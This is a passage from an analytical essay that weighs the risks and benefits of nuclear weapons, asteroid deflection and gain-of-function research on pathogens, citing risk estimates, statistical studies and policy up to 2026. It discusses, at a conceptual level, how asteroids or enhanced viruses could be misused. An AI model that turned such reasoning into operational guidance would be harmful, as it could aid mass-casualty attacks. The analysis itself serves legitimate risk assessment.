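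Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has about 620 warheads, most of them stored away from their missiles. It may now keep a few dozen on deployed forces, and it is building an early-warning system. If China moves towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, it will have to learn to recognise false alarms, as the Americans and Soviets did.

### Did the weapons prevent a greater war?

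Nuclear weapons can only have increased the risk of nuclear war, because that risk did not exist before 1945. Their defenders argue that they still lowered the total risk of catastrophe by preventing another war between great powers.

A government starts a war when it expects to gain more than it loses. Governments have often misjudged this with conventional weapons, because the fighting decides who wins. Against an enemy whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike, even a winning army can't protect its own cities. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack, since a 10% chance of losing the capital outweighs the gain of almost any province. If this reasoning is right, nuclear-armed rivals should avoid large wars with each other, and since 1945 they have. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, but both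 conflicts stayed limited.

The absence of war between the great powers since 1945 has possible explanations other than nuclear deterrence, including the memory of two world wars, American alliances, trade and the United Nations. Nuclear weapons also caused some of the crises they are supposed to have contained. The Cuban missile crisis began because the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on the island, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two.

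*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) uses statistics to examine whether the years since 1945 look unusual compared with the previous century, and so whether there is anything to explain. It covers 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and classes the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, and five began from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen years.

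Clauset then simulated histories in which the likelihood of large wars never changes. In the version in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he kept the real starting dates and drew each war's size at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars. War sizes vary so much that long quiet periods arise by chance, and by this test the postwar peace is ordinary. He calculated that its pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance, a range also reported in University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner.

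His 62% is the chance of finding such a peace anywhere in the record. Under the deterrence argument, the peace should come specifically after 1945, which is less likely to happen by chance. If large wars occurred at random at their average rate over the whole record, the 64 years from 1940 would contain about 8.5 of them on average, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 15%. That is weak evidence of a change, since the usual standard is 5% or less.

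The test also covers a wider class of wars than the theory does. It counts Korea and Vietnam as large wars, but nobody claims that nuclear weapons prevent wars of that kind. Wars between great powers are too rare for any statistical test to reveal much about them. Clauset rules out only a dramatic change in the overall process that produces wars, not a smaller one. He has also said, in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a model with information on who fought and why might detect a change sooner.

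Other statisticians have found a change in much the same data. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the deaths in all the wars, where earlier work had concentrated on the largest, and looked for the year in which the distribution most probably shifted. They found that this was 1950, and that wars tended to be less deadly afterwards. The date is uncertain, and Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo research magazine, that it could also be 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

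In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) looked for any number of shifts in the distribution of battle deaths without assuming its shape. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and possible ones in the 1830s and 1990s. The 1910 and 1950 changes fit the idea that the forty years between them were exceptionally violent at least as well as the idea that the years since have been exceptionally peaceful. They also report that Spagat and van Weezel could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war. Part of that dispute is over whether to divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

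The most recent attempt, *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), uses the frequency of words such as "anti-war" in books alongside battle deaths. It depends on the assumption, which the paper calls strong, that vocabulary and war changed at the same moment.

A shift toward less deadly war in about 1950 would fit nuclear deterrence fairly well, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but it would fit the founding of NATO that same year equally well. The replies strengthen the case that war became less deadly after the middle of the century, but they don't show how much nuclear weapons contributed.

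### Published probabilities of nuclear war

The world has gone 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without another nuclear attack, but this is limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years would still be 44%. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because only survivors can observe it. Estimates of the risk therefore have to come from experts or models.

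Williams and colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting world events, to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. The think tank PS21 (2015) asked 50 security experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years, and their average answer was 6.8%.

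Models estimate the probability of nuclear war by breaking it into steps. In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, a rate of 6% a year. He assumed that one in three such events would lead to a crisis, that a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use had a 10% to 50% chance of escalating to full-scale war. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of a full-scale war starting this way.

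A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built one for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that starts with a false alarm. They combined the known rate of alarms with assumptions about how often leaders would mistake one for an attack and launch.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
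| Williams and colleagues, specialists | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| PS21, experts | More deaths than the Second World War | 0.28% |
| Hellman, chain of events | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, fault tree | US–Russian war from a false alarm | roughly 0.02% to 7% |

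(The survey figures are spread evenly over the years they cover.)

The models are no more objective than the surveys. Hellman's range comes entirely from two probabilities that he had to guess, and the fault tree depends on how a frightened president would behave, for which there is almost no data. The surveys have the same problem, because nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars. The table does suggest that informed people put the hazard between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a percent a year, and that modellers who try to account for their own ignorance get a much wider range.

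### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the deaths a nuclear war could cause would occur far from the explosions, from famine. Burning cities produce soot. If the fires are intense enough, the soot rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years, which lowers temperatures and causes harvests to fail.

In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues modeled how nuclear war would affect climate, crops and fisheries. In their largest case, a war between the United States, Russia and their allies with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, about 360 million people die directly and more than 5 billion could starve within two years. A war between India and Pakistan with 250 such warheads could starve about 2 billion. In both cases, the researchers assumed that international food trade would stop. Fewer people would starve if countries rationed food well and people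 ate the grain that now feeds livestock.

The main dispute is over how much soot would rise too high for rain to remove. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough to be rained out, with little effect on the climate. The amount depends on how much there is to burn in a modern city and how fiercely it burns, which nobody can test at full scale. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found large gaps in knowledge at every step from the fires to the effects on food.

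If Xia and colleagues are roughly right, the fall in warheads since 1986 improved safety less than it appears. Their largest scenario involves about as many warheads as are deployed today, and a twentieth of that number could still cause a famine worse than any on record. The cuts may have reduced the chance of war, but the worst outcome of a war is largely unchanged.

### Which readings the case satisfies

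On the end-state reading, nuclear weapons have lowered risk only if the yearly risk is lower now than before they existed. They almost certainly fail this test for extinction risk, because conventional war hardly threatened the species, while Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the coming century.

Nuclear weapons might lower the net risk of catastrophes that kill tens of millions. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War, or about 0.56% a year. Using that as the risk in a world without nuclear weapons favors the weapons, since Clauset found no sign that they had changed it. If the weapons add a risk of 0.05% a year, as the superforecasters estimated, they must prevent more than about 9% of such wars to lower the total yearly risk. At the specialists' estimate of 0.24%, they must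 prevent more than 43%.

That comparison treats all catastrophes as equal, but a nuclear war could be much larger than a conventional world war. If nuclear weapons prevent every repeat of the Second World War, at 80 million deaths each, they save about 450,000 lives in an average year. They would still kill more people than they save if the average nuclear catastrophe killed more than about 180 million people on the specialists' figure, or about 940 million on the superforecasters'. Both thresholds halve if the weapons prevent only half of these wars, and rise if a third world war without them would have been much worse than the second. The dispute over soot therefore matters as much to the net effect as the dispute over deterrence.

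The total-risk reading is harder to satisfy because it includes the early decades. If Kennedy's lower estimate of a one-in-three chance of war was right, and that war would have gone nuclear, the Cuban crisis alone carried a cumulative hazard of 0.405, as much as 72 years of the assumed risk of a world war. A defender of the weapons has to hold that Kennedy overestimated the danger, or that deterrence prevented nearly every great war that would otherwise have come. Neither claim is absurd, but nobody has established either. The future counts as well, because the danger from existing arsenals is a state risk. Nielsen asks whether the world can go another thousand years without nuclear war. At an annual risk of 0.05%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long is about 62%, and at 0.24% it is about 9%.

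There is little reason to think that a later bomb would have been safer. Most of the locks, procedures and treaties came after the weapons, often after an accident or crisis showed the need for them, so a later start would probably have delayed these precautions too. A delay might have helped if governments had used it to agree on international control. Some American officials proposed this in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

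## Asteroid deflection

Asteroid deflection means pushing an asteroid that is on course for Earth so that it misses. A catastrophe, in this section, is an impact that kills more than a billion people or, in the worst case, everyone. Much of the dispute over nuclear weapons is about how likely a great war would be without them. Astronomers know the natural danger from asteroids far better, and it is so low that a tiny added risk could cancel the whole benefit of removing it.

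Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They made the same case in a letter to Nature, *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, and people now call this problem the deflection dilemma.

Sagan and Ostro had in mind a series of nuclear explosions close to the asteroid, each giving it a small push, because one big push could break it apart. Using this method to attack would be harder than using it to defend, since only a narrow range of paths hit the Earth and a defender can choose any path that misses. Sagan and Ostro didn't think it was vastly harder. They calculated with two colleagues that about 60 megatons of explosions could put one known asteroid, 1991 OA, on a collision course with Earth in 2070.

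They acknowledged that suitable asteroids were rare. Of the hundred or so large ones then known, about one a century would pass close enough to divert. But they thought some 2,000 existed, and once surveys had found nearly all of them, an attacker might need only a few years to pick one and send it into the Earth. They most feared an attacker who wanted to kill indiscriminately, and recalled that Hitler in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive. They also worried about careless operators. They thought misuse was probably much more likely than a natural impact, but did not estimate its probability.

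### How often asteroids strike

Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones. Nesvorny (2024) estimates that objects more than 9 metres across strike about 0.034 times a year. For those over 140 metres, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the orbits of five million objects over 150 years. They found only three collisions, so their estimate of about 9 impacts per 100,000 years is rough. Two other recent studies estimate 4 over the same period. Sagan and Ostro put the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of about 1.5 kilometres.

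| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over 9 metres | 30 years | Usually breaks up in the atmosphere |
| Over 140 metres | 11,000 to 25,000 years | Can devastate a region |
| Over about 1.5 kilometres | Roughly 500,000 years | More than a billion deaths |
| About 10 kilometres | 100 million years (assumed) | Possible human extinction |

The last row is an assumption, because nobody knows how often an impact large enough to kill every human occurs. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across. Counting every impact of that size as the end of humanity makes deflection look more beneficial, since some people might survive one.

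The length of time humans have survived puts an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall reasoned in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that if natural causes often wiped out species like ours, our ancestors would probably not have lasted so long. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If the risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, the limit cited earlier, the chance of lasting that long would be only 10%, so the true risk is probably lower. Using only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* and requiring near certainty, they still get a limit of 1 in 14,000 a year.

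Survivorship bias could distort this record too, but the three researchers tested several models of the bias and found that it usually changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias could be severe if intelligent observers always took a fixed, very long time to appear, but the researchers consider this implausible. Their limit of 1 in 870,000 covers all natural causes, and the assumed rate for extinction-level impacts alone is about 115 times lower.

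### How little misuse would cancel the benefit

Perfect deflection can remove at most the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million per century. If the ability to move large asteroids adds a greater risk than that of someone using one to wipe out humanity, it makes extinction more likely. If ten countries had the ability, the chance of each causing extinction this way would have to average less than 1 in 10 million per century for the total risk to fall. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, about 1 in 1,000 over the coming century, is a thousand times the risk that deflection could remove.

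Suppose deflection technology can be misused for only one century, until reliable controls rule it out, and the chance of misuse in that century is 1 in 10,000. Perfect protection from asteroids would take 10,000 years to offset that risk.

The threshold is less strict for impacts that kill a billion people without ending the species. One such impact every 500,000 years is a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, 200 times the extinction figure. Someone who cares mainly about extinction should therefore be warier of deflection than someone who counts expected deaths. Nobody can predict the behaviour of future governments precisely enough to say whether the real risk of misuse is above or below either threshold.

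### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disagrees with Sagan and Ostro, at least for the near term. An asteroid is a poor weapon of war. A government with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities within an hour, while diverting an asteroid takes years, depends on finding a suitable one, and could hurt the attacker too. Other countries might also notice in time to push it away again.

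Sagan and Ostro had anticipated some of this. They agreed that many countries would watch an asteroid making a close pass, and that the repeated explosions might reveal an attacker. But they doubted that governments would share all their orbital data or pay to look for explosions 300 million kilometres away. They also suggested that an attacker might hide the bombs behind the asteroid.

The replies are convincing about a state that wants to win a war, but less so about a ruler who wants to kill everyone. Such a ruler would have to control a space programme for years without being stopped, and would need a reason to prefer an asteroid to other weapons. Sagan and Ostro wrote that deflecting an asteroid towards Earth was the only known way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation. But if Xia and colleagues are right about famine after a nuclear war, the largest arsenals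 can already kill billions. Deflection would then add most to the danger from a country with good rockets and few warheads. These limits make misuse much less likely than the dilemma alone suggests, but nobody has shown that the chance is below one in a million per century.

Smaller impacts, which defenders of deflection can also cite, are much more common but add little to the expected death toll. If every impact by an asteroid over 140 metres killed a million people, the average toll would be 40 to 90 deaths a year. The real figure must be much lower, because many would fall in the sea or in empty country. Sagan and Ostro's estimate for larger impacts, 1.5 billion deaths every 500,000 years, averages 3,000 a year. However, a defence against smaller impacts also needs far less power.

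A small impact could do more harm if someone mistook it for an attack. In 1908 an asteroid exploded over Siberia and flattened 2,000 square kilometres of forest. The London Review of Books' *paradoxes of planetary defence* suggests that the same explosion fifty years later might have set off a nuclear war. Early warning would reduce that danger even if nobody could move the asteroid.

### Surveys first, deflection when needed

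Sagan and Ostro supported a survey but wanted to put off building deflection technology until astronomers found a threatening asteroid. Telescopes can't change an asteroid's path, but they let astronomers calculate it. According to Nugent and colleagues, no known object has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. Finding asteroids therefore lowers the assessed risk, because only undiscovered ones remain a worry.

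The Spaceguard survey plan that Sagan and Ostro discussed aimed to find more than 95% of asteroids over a kilometre wide within 30 years, for $300 million. By July 2023 astronomers knew of 853, according to NASA figures in UNLV's *Nea growth statistics 1980--2021jul05*. Nesvorny estimates that about 936 exist, so surveys had found roughly 91%. If the rest are no more dangerous than average, the risk of a global catastrophe from an asteroid falls from 1 in 5,000 per century to about 1 in 56,000. The chance of misuse needed to cancel the benefit of deflection also falls by a factor of eleven.

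Surveys have made less progress with smaller asteroids. By various estimates, astronomers have found between 38% and 55% of those over 140 metres, although a US law required NASA to find 90% by 2020. A more complete catalogue would also help an attacker choose an asteroid, but only if the attacker were able to move it.

Waiting to build deflection technology until it is needed is a simple case of choosing the order in which technologies arrive. The delay adds little risk if the warning is long, and Sagan and Ostro expected many decades of notice for a large asteroid. On their figures, the chance that one will hit this century is only 1 in 5,000, so a world that waited would probably get through the century without the technology or its risks.

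Comets are the main exception because some fall towards the Sun from far beyond the outermost planet and would give only a few months' warning, too little time to build a defence. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. They still opposed a standing defence, which they considered unaffordable and probably more dangerous than the comets.

### DART and Hera

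NASA tested deflection on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth. Dimorphos is about 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. DART weighed about 500 kilograms and was travelling at 6.1 kilometres a second, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026). The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, much more than scientists had predicted. Rubble flying off the surface added to the push, like exhaust from a rocket.

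The asteroid's speed changed by 2.6 millimetres a second. When an asteroid orbits the Sun, a push along its path also changes the length of its orbit, so the asteroid drifts about three times as far as the change in speed alone would take it. A push this size would move it about 250 kilometres a year, or the Earth's radius in about 26 years. This fits Nugent and colleagues' view that such a mission would need years to decades of notice.

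An asteroid one kilometre wide has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, if equally dense. A collision identical to DART's would take more than 7,000 years to move it by the Earth's radius. A close pass by a planet can magnify a small push, but few asteroids make one at the right time. A spacecraft like DART is therefore almost useless for aiming a large asteroid at the Earth, although Sagan and Ostro wrote that their argument applied equally to high-speed collisions. The dilemma applies in full only to much more powerful methods, such as nuclear explosions.

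The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since reached the two asteroids, and its team presented the first findings on 25 November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the collision flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. The other sides look much as they did in 2022. Dimorphos is now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting the pair.

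Hera has yet to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which scientists need to calculate how much momentum the asteroid gained. It gained a little under three times DART's momentum if it is roughly a sphere with a density of 1.8 tonnes per cubic metre, and nearly four times if the density is 2.4. Hera is due to move closer in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of them with a radar to look inside an asteroid.

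Scientists can't yet say with confidence how another asteroid would respond to the same blow. Better measurements will help both attackers and defenders, but for now the uncertainty hampers an attacker more, because an attacker needs a precise result and a defender can push harder than necessary.

### The 2024 YR4 alert

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1%.

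The estimated probability of an impact can rise because astronomers have narrowed down the asteroid's path, not because the asteroid is coming closer. At first, they know only a long stretch of space through which it might pass, and the Earth fills a tiny part of that stretch. As they narrow the stretch, the Earth fills more of it and the probability rises. If further observations show that the Earth lies outside it, the probability drops to almost nothing.

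By February 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 was so faint that only large telescopes could follow it. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network's observatories divided the observing time, with enough overlap to check each other's results. Observations in the second half of the month ruled out a collision with Earth in 2032. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained until the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out that impact too, and explained that it knew the orbit better but the orbit itself had not changed. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives the asteroid's diameter as about 61 metres and excludes any impact on the Earth or Moon for at least a century.

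The alert ended well but exposed a weakness in building deflection spacecraft only when they are needed. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many possible launch dates, including some that would suit an impactor like DART. But *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on the search for earlier images, described further observations as impractical until 2028, too late to prepare such a mission. The Webb telescope made them two years sooner, and they were among the faintest observations of an asteroid ever made.

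Small asteroids are hard to find early but easier to move. If 2024 YR4 is as dense as Dimorphos, it has about a fifteenth of the mass. An impact like DART's on Dimorphos could then shift 2024 YR4 by the Earth's radius in about two years, if it held together and responded in the same way. A few years' notice might be enough if a spacecraft were already waiting. Keeping one ready would add almost nothing to the risk of extinction, because the spacecraft couldn't turn a large asteroid into a weapon.

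## Research on dangerous pathogens

A new virus can circle the world in weeks, while vaccines and drugs usually take years, so virologists study dangerous viruses in advance, and some alter them. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property. The disputed kind makes a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. Its defenders accept some risk of accident and misuse now in return for better vaccines, surveillance and treatments later. In this section, a catastrophe is a pandemic that kills millions of people or, at worst, ends civilisation.

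### Two precedents

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to pause the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

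Nobody has traced an epidemic to this work, and the benefits came quickly. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* also lists pest-resistant crops and new cancer therapies among the benefits. The moratorium delayed research by about seven months, but the guidelines have lasted much longer than the fears behind them. NIH (2026) did not propose replacing them until August 2026, with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce bureaucracy for low-risk research.

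Influenza research has a worse record. The H1N1 type of the virus disappeared from humans in 1957, when another type replaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-east China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 20, because older people had been exposed to it before it disappeared. The genes of the 1977 virus were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, although influenza mutates constantly and should have changed a great deal if it had been circulating unnoticed for two decades. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* concludes that the virus had been in storage, and infers from the few genetic differences that it escaped about a year before anyone detected it.

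It isn't clear how the virus behind the 1977 H1N1 pandemic escaped. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work. Many samples of the virus, though not all, were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of weakened viruses used in live vaccines and suggests a vaccine study. The timing also fits a vaccine study. In April 1976, experts at a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because the vaccine virus might spread. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, they were responding to reports that investigators outside Western Europe planned to test such vaccines. No government has acknowledged a release.

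If the virus came from a vaccine trial, the pandemic was caused by research meant to prevent one. The illness was mild in most people. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but 700,000 is a common figure. Descendants of the virus circulated until 2009.

### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

The modern dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered versions that spread between ferrets. The teams wanted to find genetic changes that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses, as *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains. Critics feared that the new viruses would escape, or that someone would use the published results to make a weapon.

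The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance of an accident in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They stressed that they supported most research on deadly pathogens and objected only to making new ones that could cause a pandemic. They started with data from American high-containment laboratories, where workers had caught four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Earlier models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak too large to stop.

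The death toll estimate assumed that a pandemic would infect roughly a quarter to a third or more of the world's seven billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
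| Deaths in the pandemic | about 20 million | about 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

These risks build up over a research programme. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered ten laboratories working for ten years. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, the chance of at least one infection over the programme is about 18%. If one infection in ten spreads widely, the programme has about a 2% chance of causing a pandemic.

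Fouchier replied in 2015 that average rates for American laboratories did not apply to his own. He used infection data for viruses only, then lowered his estimate further to account for his laboratory's extra containment, trained staff, vaccination, antiviral drugs and plans to isolate anyone exposed. His result was less than one pandemic every 33 billion years.

The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of at least three million. The chance that an infection spreads can't explain much of this gap, since it varies only twelvefold across Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, and the death toll isn't part of the calculation. Nearly all the gap comes from different estimates of the chance that an infected worker leaves the laboratory and mixes with other people. Fouchier's estimate of that chance is tiny because he multiplied together the risk reductions from many safeguards.

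As with the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack, this works only if the safeguards fail independently, and some don't. A worker who never notices an exposure won't take antiviral drugs or go into isolation. Some accidents also bypass containment. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control discovered that it had sent another laboratory a sample of mild influenza contaminated with H5N1. That same year, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In 2005 samples of an influenza type that had not circulated since 1968 were sent by mistake to laboratories in 18 countries.

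Even a small doubt about independence can change the result. If there is a 99% chance that Fouchier is right and a 1% chance that the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the overall risk is about 1 in a million a year, roughly 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

The 1977 pandemic is also hard to reconcile with such small numbers. Scientists first isolated human influenza in 1933, and research has probably caused at least one pandemic since. If a thousand laboratories had each run Fouchier's level of risk, the world would expect one in 33 million years. Laboratories in the 1970s were less careful than his, and a vaccine trial is a different activity, so 1977 doesn't refute him directly. It does show that an estimate for one excellent laboratory is a poor guide to what happens when many countries take up the work. (Whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory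 accident remains in dispute, so it can't settle the question.)

Lipsitch and Inglesby's high figure is doubtful for other reasons. They assume that a virus could become highly contagious among people and still kill 60% of those it infects. That death rate comes from reported cases, which probably leave out many mild ones. Their infection rate also comes mostly from work with other pathogens. Their low estimate is easier to defend, and even that is 2,000 expected deaths a year, which is a lot for one laboratory.

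### What the research would have to deliver

On the low estimate, a laboratory would have to save more than 2,000 lives a year on average to justify the risk of an accident. Almost any benefit would justify the risk on Fouchier's estimate, because even the chance of a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only about 0.04 expected deaths a year.

Dangerous research should be credited only with saving lives that safer research would not have saved. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, identifies this as central to the case made by Lipsitch and his colleagues, who want each study judged by its extra benefit over the alternatives. In Scientific American, Lipsitch argued that the benefit for surveillance was small, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes in ways that scientists barely understand. He added that methods for predicting pandemics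 had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. That is a strong point against the ferret studies, whose main justification was prediction, but it matters less for the development of vaccines and drugs.

NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and the firm delivered its final report in 2016. Because data on accidents were poor, Gryphon mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones instead of estimating the chance of a pandemic. It found that most gain-of-function work added little to the risk of handling the natural virus, but that a few kinds of change added a lot, such as making a dangerous coronavirus more contagious or helping an influenza strain evade existing immunity. Some of the work had benefits that were hard to get in any other way, including vaccine strains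 that grow well enough for mass production.

Gryphon's comparison helps a government decide which experiments to examine most closely. It can't show whether any of them is worth doing, because a tenfold increase in risk may be trivial or terrible depending on the starting risk, and Fouchier and his critics disagreed about how high that was.

### American policy from 2012 to 2026

In January 2012 the influenza researchers Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more contagious in mammals. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS. A federal advisory board recommended lifting this pause once a system of oversight was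 in place, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and the government lifted it in December 2017. A broader policy followed in 2024.

President Trump ordered much stricter rules in May 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the earlier ones. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or contagious, helping it defeat vaccines or drugs, changing the hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

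Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding after a new independent body reviews it. A scientist whose project unexpectedly leads to one has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance, and research institutions 180 days to set up their own review committees.

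The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review of research with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it gives no number for either, so much depends on how reviewers interpret these terms. According to a footnote, benefits for vaccines and drugs should also be weighed against the harm, so the ban is less absolute than its title suggests.

The American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would hinder the country's response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, welcomed the change. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he notes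 that the policy prohibits studies like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he praises its review of borderline cases, arguing that no list could anticipate every risky experiment.

The policy does not directly restrict work that other governments or private companies fund. A ban could raise total global risk if the same experiments move to laboratories with weaker safeguards, although the United States funds so much of this research that a large part of it would probably stop. Purely computational work, including designing new pathogens with software, also remains legal unless it involves a country or person on a restricted list.

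Such a design is dangerous only once someone turns it into a physical organism, so companies that sell made-to-order DNA are an important checkpoint. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October 2026, under a new American standard, these companies are expected to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared in early October.

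### Is faster science worth the danger?

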